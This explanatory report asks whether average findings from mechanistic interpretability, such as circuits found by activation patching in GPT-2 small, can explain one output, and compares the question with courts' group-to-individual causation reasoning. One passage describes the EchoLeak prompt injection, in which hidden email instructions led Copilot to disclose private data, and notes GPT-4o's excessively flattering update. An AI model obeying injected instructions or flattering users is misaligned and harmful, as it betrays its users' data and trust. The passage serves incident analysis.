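# When findings about a model's mechanisms on average can explain one output

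## From an average finding to one output

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, produce their outputs. Researchers record a trained network's internal activity and switch parts of it off to try to work out which part does what. Most of their results are population-level findings, which describe behaviour over many inputs. A typical finding is that a small group of parts accounts, on average, for most of a model's success on a set of test sentences.

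After something goes wrong with an AI system, the people dealing with it usually have a narrower question. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer wants to know why it did so on that day, with that request. The answer would be a single-output explanation, which is a claim about what caused one output. Averages over many inputs can support such a claim only if further conditions hold, and the averages don't establish that they do.

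### How a model produces a token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands long. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, go through a single step. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and transforms these vectors layer by layer. From the vector at the last position it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

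p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. A procedure called the decoder then picks the next token, often by a random draw. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) covers two common ways to narrow the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens up to a total probability of p. The new token is added to the text, and the step repeats.

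Random sampling makes it harder to say what caused an output. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences that name two people and then have one give something to the other. If Mary and John have gone to a shop and the text continues "John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but its mean probability was only 49%. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would therefore produce some other token about half the time.

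Explaining why the model wrote "Mary" means explaining both why "Mary" had the probability it had and why it was drawn. A pseudo-random number determines the draw. Interpretability is about the probability, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field as explaining a network's output distribution, leaving aside the text that the surrounding system produces from it. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a run repeats exactly if the weights, context, decoder, random number generator state and numerical environment all stay fixed. Outside the laboratory, they often don't. In an agent, where a program parses the model's text into actions, one different token can lead to a different database query or code edit.

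### Components, features and circuits

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the usual design for language models. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one block called an MLP. An attention head carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, while an MLP transforms the vector at a single position. Heads and MLPs are the model's components, and a component's activations are the numbers it outputs on a given prompt. Components pass information to each other through the residual stream. Each one reads from the stream and adds its output back, as Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

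A feature is a pattern of internal activity to which researchers have given a human-readable meaning, such as "a person's name". That meaning is a hypothesis. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature in purely geometric terms and treats its meaning as a separate matter that needs its own evidence.

A circuit is a small set of a model's components that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on a task. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary-and-John sentences has 26 attention heads. In the main stages, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, and a later group uses this signal to steer attention away from "John". Near the output, a group called name mover heads copies the remaining name, "Mary", into the prediction.

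### Patching and ablation on one sentence

The main tool for finding this out is activation patching, which replaces a component's activity with its activity from a different input. Makou and colleagues break patching into three runs of the model. For the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the runs are as follows.

1. In the clean run, the experimenter feeds in the sentence as it stands and saves every activation.
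2. In the corrupt run, the experimenter changes a single word, so that the sentence ends "Mary gave an apple to". The right answer is now "John". *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) uses pairs of just this form.
3. In the patched run, the experimenter feeds in the clean sentence again, overwrites the output of one head with the value saved from the corrupt run, and lets the rest of the computation proceed.

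The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". In an invented example, it is 3.5 in the clean run, which is close to the real average for this task, and −3.5 in the corrupt run. At a temperature of 1, a difference of 3.5 makes "Mary" about 33 times as probable as "John". If patching one head lowers the difference to 1.0, that patch has moved it 2.5 of the 7 points between the two runs. If the difference stays at 3.5, either the head carried nothing relevant or another component compensated.

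*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this direction noising. It tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. In denoising, the experimenter puts a clean activation into the corrupt run and checks whether "Mary" comes back, which tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can identify different components. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary", noising one of them changes nothing because the other still works, while denoising either one restores the answer. If the circuit needs both heads, noising either one disrupts the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. An experimenter who works in only one direction can therefore miss real parts of the mechanism.

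The choice of corrupt prompt matters as much. Replacing "John gave" with "Mary gave" reveals components that help determine which of the two people is the recipient. Putting three new names into the sentence affects far more components. Neither change reveals a component that behaves the same on the original and corrupt prompts, such as one that responds to English grammar in general, however important it is.

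Ablation removes a component's contribution without needing a second prompt, by setting its activity to zero (zero ablation) or to an average over a reference set (mean ablation). Wang and colleagues preferred the average because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the usual level of activity. Their reference sentences had the same templates but three unrelated names, so the average keeps the information that a name belongs in a certain place but removes the information about which name it is.

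### From many prompts to one circuit

Everything so far concerned a single sentence, and researchers seldom stop there. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, set out the standard workflow. It represents the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. For every edge e and every prompt x_i in a dataset D, a method computes an attribution score s(e; x_i), an estimate of how much that edge contributes on that prompt. Some methods obtain the score by actually ablating the edge; faster ones approximate the result from gradients. The scores for each edge then go into an average over the n prompts:

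s_D(e) = (1/n) Σ_i s(e; x_i)

The researchers rank the edges by this average and define the circuit as the smallest top-ranked set that reproduces enough of the model's behaviour, generally 80% or more, on held-out prompts.

Averaging an edge's scores across prompts hides how they vary. An edge that scores 0.6 on each of ten prompts has the same average as one that scores 1.0 on six of them and 0 on the other four, and scores of +1 and −1 cancel. Rai and colleagues object that the workflow assumes, without testing, that the model handles all the examples in the same way. If it doesn't, the procedure still returns one circuit. Averaging is optional. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model, and their circuits for the Mary-and-John task cluster by prompt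 format.

The share of the full model's behaviour that a circuit alone reproduces is its faithfulness. Rai and colleagues compute it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the average logit difference, G the full model, C the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ the empty circuit, in which nothing survives the ablation. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model on this measure, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty circuit. Scores above 1 occur when the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does, and negative ones when it falls below the empty baseline.

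A circuit can have a high average score and still fail on individual prompts. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on each of ten prompts, and the empty circuit has one of −0.5. A circuit that reaches 3.6 on nine prompts and −1.4 on the tenth averages 3.1, so its faithfulness is 3.6 / 4.0, or 0.9, even though it prefers the wrong name on the tenth prompt. Real circuits show the same problem. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the circuit of Wang and colleagues at 0.956, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the errors that GPT-2 small makes on the task. The high score therefore gives little reason to think that the circuit explains any particular one of those errors.

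### Four questions inside one "why"

"Why did this happen?" can be a question about the inside of the model, the prompt, training, or what came after the output. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's assistant 365 Copilot, helps distinguish these questions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses the vulnerability, which let an attacker send an email with hidden instructions that would cause the assistant's language model to reveal private data.

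The hidden text in the email is fairly clearly the part of the prompt that produced the disclosure, but how the model processed that text is unclear. According to Ezell and colleagues, Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway, and the public record does not show which. Explaining the disclosure through training would require identifying the data and feedback that left the model prone to follow such text, which is hard even for developers. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, might together have caused the problem.

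The remaining question is whether an output caused a later harm. Ezell and colleagues use the definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, under which an event is an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of a system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm such as injury or damage to property. Establishing that link requires finding out who received the data and what they did with it, which no study of attention heads can reveal.

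Circuit findings bear on what happened inside the model. Changing the prompt can test them, since a claim about a mechanism implies that some changes will alter the output and others will not. If the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, then mentioning Mary a second time should disrupt it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence like "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When they instead added a mention of the other person, John, which should not disrupt the mechanism, the rate was 0.4%. The control makes this decent evidence for the mechanism, although it is again evidence about rates.

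### The inference and its missing premises

The step from a population-level finding to a single-output explanation usually goes like this:

(1) On dataset D, component C has a large average effect.

(2) This output resembles those in D.

(3) Therefore C caused this output.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident investigator's task as reconstructing what happened in one event and why, so the investigator needs (3). Finding patterns across many events is a separate kind of analysis. An auditor needs (3) whenever a conclusion concerns a particular output, because assurance standards require sufficient and appropriate evidence for each conclusion, and evidence from inside a model can belong to the wrong case. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) sets out to measure this failure.

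The argument is invalid as it stands. Joshi and colleagues trace the gap to a difference between two kinds of causal claim. Patching and ablation show that an intervention changes the model's behaviour on average over a set of prompts. Statement (3) is most naturally read as a claim about one prompt, that the output on x₀ would have been different if C had been off. Lawyers draw a similar distinction between general causation (a factor can produce outcomes of this type) and specific causation (it did so here). Interpretability papers often blur this distinction. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attributed this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable results.

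Four further premises would let an average finding explain one output. One is that the case belongs to the population studied rather than merely resembling it. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, a mechanistic explanation holds relative to a particular behaviour and distribution of examples. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly limit patching results to the prompts tested. Wang and colleagues place the sentences with a second "Mary" outside their analysis, although these look like ordinary examples of the task, because some heads attend to the additional name in a pattern absent from the original sentences.

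Knowing that an output belongs to the population helps explain it only if the mechanism is shared within that population. Rai and colleagues object to the untested hypothesis that it is shared, and studies of differences between prompts give some reason to doubt it.

Even if the mechanism is shared, it can explain this output only if it was also active in this run. The name mover heads direct an average of 59% of their attention to the right name, but an investigator can't tell from that average where their attention went on this prompt.

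Finally, using an average finding to explain one output can mean assuming that no other cause would have sufficed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists a related limit of mechanistic analysis, which is that researchers may find a real causal pathway and still be unable to tell whether it is one of several that jointly produce the behaviour. Wang and colleagues expected the circuit to fail when they ablated all the name mover heads at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the copying. The name movers may well have produced "Mary" in an ordinary run, but these figures suggest that "Mary" would usually have been the top prediction without them too.

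## How courts move from group evidence to one person's case

American courts have had to apply group averages to individual cases for decades, mostly in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals. The scientific evidence in these lawsuits comes from studies of thousands of people, but the person suing has to prove what made her ill. Judges have been inconsistent about how far the studies can support her claim, but their rulings show where the inference from group to individual tends to fail.

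### The Lipitor litigation

More than 3,000 women sued Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Each had to prove general causation, meaning that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and specific causation, meaning that it caused hers. Epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, deals with general causation, as Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter of the manual that US judges consult on scientific evidence. They consider a conclusion about an individual plaintiff beyond the discipline's limits, although courts have developed a body of law for drawing one.

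Even general causation depended on the dose. Lipitor comes in tablets of 10, 20, 40 and 80 mg, and the trial judge wanted an analysis of each. The plaintiffs' expert had found no statistically significant link with diabetes at 10 mg, and the opinions on 20 and 40 mg were inferences from the results at 10 and 80 mg. The judge therefore excluded the opinions on those three doses and allowed only the one on 80 mg.

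Elizabeth Murphy, a doctor, testified on specific causation about Juanita Hempstead, one of four plaintiffs whose cases were to go first. Hempstead's other risk factors included her age, weight and family history, and several of the factors Murphy identified carried a far greater risk than Lipitor. Murphy responded that the studies had adjusted for age and weight and still found more diabetes among people taking the drug. That is a decent reason to think Lipitor adds to the risk whatever a patient's age and weight, but it doesn't show whether Hempstead's weight would have given her diabetes anyway.

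In *Plaintiffs Appealing Case Management Order 100 v. Pfizer, Inc.* (2018), the Fourth Circuit upheld the exclusion of Murphy's testimony. The judges pointed out that if her reasoning were enough, nobody would need evidence of specific causation. The trial judge had also invited the remaining plaintiffs to submit their own evidence. One group could show only that they had no diabetes before taking Lipitor, developed it afterwards and lacked certain risk factors. In *In re Lipitor*, the judge assumed that these plaintiffs had taken 80 mg, a dose for which they had admissible evidence of general causation, but still ruled for Pfizer.

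### Framework and diagnostic evidence

Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, argue that all expert evidence raises the problem of applying group findings to one person, whether the expert is a toxicologist or a psychologist. They divide this evidence into two types. Framework evidence describes general patterns, for example that benzene can cause leukaemia or that witnesses are less accurate when the culprit has a weapon. Diagnostic evidence concerns what happened in a particular case, for example that benzene caused this plaintiff's leukaemia or that this witness picked the wrong man.

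In one example, a 38-year-old woman with breast cancer is suing a doctor who never recommended a mammogram. The doctor's expert testifies that research shows the best age for a mammogram is between 40 and 50. The patient's expert knows the research but has seen hundreds of women, some with similar histories, and believes the patient should have had a mammogram at 35. The doctor's expert is giving framework evidence, and the patient's expert is giving diagnostic evidence.

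Faigman and colleagues want judges to apply separate standards of admissibility to framework evidence and diagnostic evidence. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, federal judges have had to check whether an expert's methods are valid, for instance by asking whether anyone has tested them and how often they go wrong. The answers can differ for the two types of evidence. Many good experiments may establish that a visible weapon makes witnesses less accurate, but they don't measure how often a psychologist who hears about one robbery can tell whether the witness was mistaken. Someone would have to measure the error rate of that judgement separately. Diagnostic testimony is inadmissible without an admissible framework, but a framework can be admissible even when nobody can apply it to the case.

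Researchers who study eyewitnesses accept this almost unanimously. They will explain what makes identifications unreliable, but they won't even estimate the probability that a particular witness was right. Courts have disagreed about whether experts should discuss the particular witnesses. In *United States v. Smith* (2009), the court let an expert teach the jury about the research but not discuss the witnesses in the case. In *State v. McLean* (2007), another court approved excluding an expert who had offered no opinion on the identification in question and had not interviewed the witnesses.

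Judges often follow the habits of the expert's profession, as Faigman and colleagues show with forensic evidence. Firearms and bite-mark examiners have testified that a match excluded every other gun or set of teeth in the world. DNA analysts use a far more powerful technique but testify only to the probability of a chance match in the population. Toxic-exposure cases are a partial exception. Faigman and colleagues found 17 federal cases with a substantive discussion of general and specific causation from before *Daubert* and 512 from after it. But they complain that once a plaintiff had proved general causation, courts usually admitted testimony on specific causation without much scrutiny. The later Lipitor ruling was stricter.

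### A relative risk above two

Some courts have used the group studies themselves as evidence about the individual. Relative risk is the rate of a disease among people exposed to something, divided by the rate among people who were not. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 unexposed people fall ill, and 25 in every 10,000 exposed people. The relative risk is 2.5, and 15 of the 25 cases are in excess of the 10 expected without exposure. On this reasoning, each of the 25 cases has a 60% chance of having been caused by the exposure. When the relative risk is above two, this chance is above 50%, which meets the civil standard of "more likely than not". The inference depends on assumptions that the mathematics of causation makes explicit.

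Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a compilation on a legal blog that leans towards defendants, shows how widely the rule spread. A California court applied it in 1982 to people who had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. In the 1984 litigation over the herbicide Agent Orange, the judge required plaintiffs who relied on epidemiology alone to show that exposure had at least doubled the rate of disease. When *Daubert* returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the judges applied the rule to Bendectin, a drug that the plaintiffs blamed for birth defects, and found that testimony that the drug had somewhat raised the likelihood of defects was not enough.

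Other courts have refused to treat the number as decisive. In 1984, a Kansas judge would not infer specific causation even from a relative risk above two, and in *McDaniel v. CSX Transportation* (1997) the court considered a doubling of risk relevant but not required. *Magistrini v. One Hour Martinizing Dry Cleaning* (2002) can be quoted for either position. The compilation cites it as stating that the threshold is 2.0, while Green and colleagues quote a later passage in which the judge called that figure "not so much a password" as one piece of evidence among others.

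The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* has become more cautious about this inference. The first edition, in 1994, gave a relative risk of 2.0 as the threshold for concluding that an agent had probably caused an individual's disease. The second, in 2000, still allowed that a relative risk could yield such a probability, but it classed specific causation as a legal question that epidemiology does not address. In their chapter for the third edition, in 2011, Green and colleagues conceded that the rule has a certain logic and then listed its assumptions. Schachtman Law's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence on Relative Risk Greater Than Two* goes through them. The study must be valid, and the plaintiff must resemble the people in it. The exposure must create new cases, not just hasten cases that would have occurred anyway, and it must act independently of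 other causes. It must not kill people in some other way before the disease can appear, or protect some of the people exposed.

The fourth edition came out in 2025. Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* reports that the epidemiology chapter has some new authors but keeps much of the third edition's chapter. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025), which also introduces the epidemiology chapter, still describes epidemiology as a discipline that studies populations.

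The assumption that a group's average risk applies to each member is the one closest to the problem with averaged circuits. A relative risk of 1.5 may mean that everyone's risk rises by half, or that a tenth of the population has five times the normal risk and the rest only slightly more than normal. A plaintiff from the vulnerable tenth would easily clear the threshold, but no one may be able to tell whether she belongs to it. Schachtman Law replies that the average is often the only basis for a plaintiff's claims about her own case, and that anyone who claims to be especially vulnerable should have to provide evidence of it. That seems fair as a rule about who bears the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that the average applies to her.

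### Ruling causes in and out

Plaintiffs who need evidence about their own case usually turn to differential etiology. A doctor first lists the possible causes of the patient's disease, which is called ruling them in. The defendant's product is listed only if there is evidence of general causation. The doctor then uses the patient's history and tests to rule causes out, and infers that the most likely remaining cause was responsible. Differential diagnosis is a separate exercise in which doctors work out which disease a patient has. Green and colleagues note that the cause of a disease often makes no difference to its treatment, so doctors may have no reason to look for it.

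*Differential Etiology*, an article on how courts use the procedure, describes it as statistical inference combined with a model of how the causes relate to each other. The article notes that much of the evidence is the same group data used to prove general causation. The procedure looks like a deduction by elimination, but the article criticises lawyers and judges for treating it as one.

Green and colleagues give an example of how ruling out other causes can raise the chance that an exposure caused one person's disease. In it, a chemical has a relative risk of 1.5, so there are 5 extra cases for every 10 background cases. The chance that the chemical caused a given case is 5 in 15, or 33%. If genes account for half the background cases and tests rule them out for this patient, only 5 background cases remain to compare with the 5 extra ones, and the chance rises to 50%. Any relative risk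 above 1.5 would then put it above 50%. Schachtman Law objects that the calculation needs a study of people without the genes, because the genes and the chemical may interact.

By the same arithmetic, ruling out known causes helps little when most background cases are unexplained. Suppose that only 1 of the 10 background cases has a known cause. When the doctor rules out that cause, 5 extra cases remain against 9 unexplained ones, and the chance that the chemical caused the disease rises only from 33% to 36%. The chemical is still probably not the cause, even though she has ruled out every known alternative. For this reason, Green and colleagues think the method is of little use for diseases whose causes are largely unknown, such as most birth defects. Courts have disagreed about how to handle this problem. Some have excluded experts who ignored unknown causes, while a Utah court treated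 it as a question of how much weight the testimony deserved.

### An unexamined rival

Peter Engilis sprayed Roundup, Monsanto's weedkiller, several times a month at his homes in Florida between 1990 and 2015. In 2014 he learned that he had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a type of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. His expert, the oncologist Andrew Schneider, ruled in Roundup as a possible cause, relying on other experts' work on general causation and on Engilis's long exposure. Schneider ruled out asbestos and other pesticides because nothing suggested that Engilis had encountered them. He ruled out obesity because a fact sheet of unclear origin listed Engilis as "negative" for it.

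At a hearing, Monsanto's lawyer produced medical records showing that Engilis had a body mass index of 32.9 in 2000 and 33 in 2014, where anything over 30 counts as obese. Schneider answered that where a person carries fat matters more than the index, but he had never spoken to Engilis or seen a photograph of him, and he conceded that he couldn't say whether Engilis was obese. He then argued that obesity does not cause this cancer, since in 34 years of practice he had seen both fat and thin people get it. That observation proves very little, because he would have seen both even if obesity doubled the risk.

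The trial judge thought the question close. The Northern District of California's *Engilis, Jr. et al v. Monsanto Company* (2023) contrasts Schneider with an earlier expert in the Roundup litigation, who had acknowledged his patient's moderate obesity and discussed a pooled analysis of studies before discounting it. The earlier expert was allowed to testify, but Schneider was excluded. The Ninth Circuit upheld that exclusion in August 2025. Engilis had no other evidence of specific causation, so Monsanto won.

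Judge Christen's ruling in *Engilis v. Monsanto Company* (2025) is narrow. Schneider had ruled out obesity as a cause of Engilis's cancer without sufficient facts. The opinion leaves open whether Engilis was obese and whether obesity caused his cancer, and it does not require an expert to eliminate every other possible cause. Schneider might have been better off admitting that he couldn't exclude obesity and giving reasons for thinking that Roundup contributed anyway. Christen also confirmed that there is no presumption in favour of admitting expert testimony, and that the side offering it must show that it more likely than not meets the requirements.

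Elimination therefore depends on how complete the list of causes is and how well the expert has checked each one. Schneider's mistake was easy to expose because obesity was on his list, but lawyers cannot question an expert in cross-examination about a cause that nobody has identified.

### Can frequencies alone decide a case?

The disagreement over relative risk is part of an older dispute about whether a court should ever find against someone on frequencies alone. Lawyers and philosophers usually argue about it using two imaginary cases. In one, a bus forces a driver off the road at night. She could not see its colour, but the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in town. In the other, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, only 499 of them have paid, and the organiser sues a randomly chosen spectator for gatecrashing. In both cases, the probability that the defendant is responsible exceeds one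 half, which seems to meet the civil standard of proof. Many people nevertheless believe that the defendant should win.

One reason is that the evidence would be the same if the defendant were innocent. If he had bought a ticket, there would still be 501 gatecrashers among the other spectators, or at least 500. A guard's report that she saw him climb the fence is different, because she would probably not have made it if he had come in through the gate. The Minnesota Supreme Court expressed a related worry in *State v. Saldana* (1982), when it excluded testimony about how people typically react to rape. The jury had to decide what happened in this case, and evidence of how most victims behave could not settle that.

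Another reason is that errors add up across cases. The organiser could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every time, including against the 499 who paid. In real litigation, as Green and colleagues explain, a company whose product has a relative risk just above two may have to pay for every case of the disease among the people exposed, although its product caused only about half of them. A company whose product falls just below two may pay nothing. Some judges and scholars would rather award damages in proportion to the probability of causation, but by 2011 courts had not adopted that approach for toxic substances.

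The standard reply is that all evidence is statistical. A jury believes the guard because people in her position are usually right, which is also a frequency, though nobody has measured it. DNA evidence explicitly depends on population frequencies, and it would be odd to exclude some of the strongest evidence courts have. Schachtman Law warns of "evidentiary nihilism" if courts reject averages where epidemiology is the only basis for a probability.

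The reply is right that all evidence relies on frequencies, but the case against the spectator still fails. A DNA laboratory compares a trace from this crime with a sample from this defendant, and if someone else had left the trace, the two would almost certainly not match. The population frequency only helps the jury judge how strong the evidence from the match is. In the rodeo case, the only observation of the defendant is that he was there. The deciding factor seems to be whether the evidence includes an observation that would probably have come out differently if the claim were false.

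### What an expert could say about a circuit

Faigman and colleagues wrote about medicine, psychology and forensic science. This report extends their distinction to circuits in models by analogy, not on the basis of any court ruling.

Suppose a firm uses GPT-2 small to fill in records of who gave what to whom. In one record, Mary's name appears a second time, and the model writes "John" where it should have written "Mary". Someone sues over the error, and an interpretability researcher testifies about the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences. She could support some statements with averages alone, but others would require evidence from the run that produced the error.

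| Statement | What would support it |
|---|---|
| "This model has attention heads that copy a name into its prediction." | Averages over the tested sentences |
| "A second mention of Mary can lead the model to prefer the wrong name." | Averages over the tested sentences |
| "In records like this one, the model prefers the wrong name about a quarter of the time." | Averages, and evidence that the record belongs with the tested sentences |
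| "The copying heads were attending to 'John' when the model made this error." | Activations from the run, or from an exact repeat of it |
| "Without those heads, the model would have preferred 'Mary'." | Ablation on this prompt |
| "No other part of the model would have led to the same error." | Tests of the rival components on this prompt |

The relative-risk rule would give her more than the first three statements. Wang and colleagues found that wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4% after a second mention of Mary, a relative risk of about 33. A court that accepted the rule could therefore find that the second mention had probably caused the error. But that finding would be about the prompt, because the figures don't show which heads were responsible. The figures also apply to this record only if it resembles the sentences in the experiment.

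Cross-examination on the heads would go much as it did for Schneider. The opposing lawyer could ask whether she had tested the backup heads, which take over when the main ones are off, on this prompt. He could also cite Zhang and colleagues' finding that the circuit fails to reproduce most of the model's errors on the task. Those errors are like the leukaemias of unknown cause, and eliminating a few rival heads would do little to show that the circuit produced this one.

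Unlike an oncologist, who can't rerun Engilis's life without Roundup, she can run the model again with the heads switched off if the firm has kept the model and the full prompt. If she could but didn't, a court would have good reason to ask why.

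## The probability that an output would not have occurred otherwise

A court that treats a doubled risk as proof is estimating the probability that the plaintiff would have stayed healthy without the drug. Statisticians have worked out what group data can establish about that probability, and their results also apply to a model component that a researcher can switch off. The data usually confine the probability to a range, which can be narrow or can run from one third to certainty.

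### Ann's headache

Much of this work is by the statistician Philip Dawid and several co-authors. In *The Probability of Causation*, Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) ask two questions about a woman called Ann. The first is whether taking aspirin will make her headache go away, which is a question about the effects of a cause. The second is whether, after she took aspirin and the headache went away, the aspirin was the reason, which is a question about the cause of an effect.

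Suppose that in a large randomised trial on people like Ann, 30% recovered with aspirin and 12% without it. Ann needs only those figures to decide whether to take aspirin. Once she has taken it and recovered, she can't use them alone to settle whether she would have recovered anyway. She already knows what happened, so no unknown event remains for her to assign a probability to, and she can't go back and see what would have happened without the aspirin.

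*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) applies the distinction to the Lipitor litigation. Good studies could have helped Juanita Hempstead decide whether to take the drug. But whether it caused her diabetes depends on what would have happened otherwise, and someone has to specify the alternative. She might have taken 40 mg instead of 80 mg, or taken the drug for two years instead of three. Ablation raises the same difficulty because zero ablation, mean ablation and patching each replace a component's normal activity with something different. An output may still occur under one of them but not under another.

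The probabilities that an outcome would not have occurred without each of its causes can also add up to more than one. If Ted smoked for 20 years, lived by a busy road and developed lung cancer, it may be true both that he would have avoided the cancer without the smoking and that he would have avoided it without the pollution. The same applies to two attention heads, so a high probability for one is not evidence of a low probability for the other.

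### Necessity and sufficiency

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished three probabilities of causation. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define them for a factor that is either present or absent and an outcome that either occurs or doesn't:

- The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the factor, given that both occurred.
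- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that the outcome would have occurred with the factor, given that the factor was absent and the outcome didn't occur.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the probability that the outcome would occur with the factor and would not occur without it, whatever actually happened.

An incident investigator wants the probability of necessity, which Dawid calls the probability of causation. The probability of sufficiency matters more to someone considering introducing a factor, such as an official who wants to know how many healthy people a chemical would make ill. The two probabilities can differ greatly. For example, almost no house fire would have happened without oxygen, but the presence of oxygen rarely leads to one.

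One equation connects all three:

PNS = P(factor and outcome) × PN + P(neither) × PS

The left side counts every case in which the factor makes the difference. The factor was present in some of those cases, so the outcome occurred, and absent in the rest, so the outcome didn't occur.

### What two rates can establish

People fall into four types, depending on whether they would recover with aspirin and whether they would recover without it. Let q be the proportion who would recover with aspirin but not without it. The trial fixes the totals in this table, and q then determines the other entries.

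| | Would not recover without aspirin | Would recover without aspirin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would recover with aspirin | q | 0.30 − q | 0.30 |
| Would not recover with aspirin | 0.88 − q | q − 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1 |

No entry can be negative, so q lies between 0.18 and 0.30. Ann is one of the 30% who recover with aspirin, so the probability that she needed it is q / 0.30, which lies between 0.6 and 1. A bigger trial wouldn't narrow this range, because the calculation already treats both rates as exact.

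The general case works in the same way. Let p1 be the rate of the outcome when the factor is present and p0 the rate when someone removes it. At most p0 of all cases can have the outcome without the factor, so q is at least p1 − p0. It can't exceed p1, because these cases all have the outcome with the factor, or 1 − p0, because they all lack it without the factor. Dividing by p1 gives

max(0, (p1 − p0) / p1) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p0) / p1)

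Tian and Pearl showed that these bounds are sharp, which means that nobody can tighten them without further data or assumptions.

When p1 is larger than p0, the lower bound equals 1 − p0/p1, which exceeds one half exactly when p1/p0 exceeds two. Courts that apply the relative-risk rule can therefore conclude from a relative risk above two that the probability of causation is above one half, provided that the rates apply to the plaintiff. But the rule is unsound when the relative risk is below two. As *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2018) points out, such a value leaves open whether the probability is above one half.

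Both situations can arise with ablation. In an invented experiment, a researcher runs the firm's model, GPT-2 small, on 100 records like the disputed one. The model always writes the most likely token, and it writes the wrong name in 90 of the records. With the name mover heads ablated, it writes the wrong name in 30. At least 60 of the 90 errors must have depended on the heads, because only 30 errors remain without them. At most 70 depended on them, because the ablated model gets only 70 records right. The probability of necessity is therefore between 60/90 and 70/90, or 0.67 and 0.78, so the heads were probably necessary for the disputed error.

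If the figures were instead 60 errors with the heads and 40 without, the range would be 0.33 to 1. Ablation might correct 20 of the errors and leave the other 40 in place, or it might correct all 60 and produce 40 new errors in records that the model used to get right. A relative risk of only 1.5 therefore gives an auditor no basis for concluding that the heads probably didn't cause the disputed error.

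The range is wide only because the researcher can't tell from two averages which records changed. If she has kept the results for each record, she can run every record both ways and count how many of the 60 errors disappeared.

### When the rates apply to the case

The bounds hold for Ann only under three conditions, which Dawid, Musio and Fienberg call fundamental. First, the people in the trial who took aspirin must have been comparable with those who didn't, which randomisation ensures. Second, the investigator must know enough about Ann to learn nothing more about how she would respond from her decision to take aspirin. If she takes it only when she feels terrible, and the investigator doesn't know how she felt, her decision suggests that she is less likely to recover. Third, Ann must be exchangeable with the people in the trial who share her known characteristics, meaning that the investigator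 has no reason to expect her to respond differently from them.

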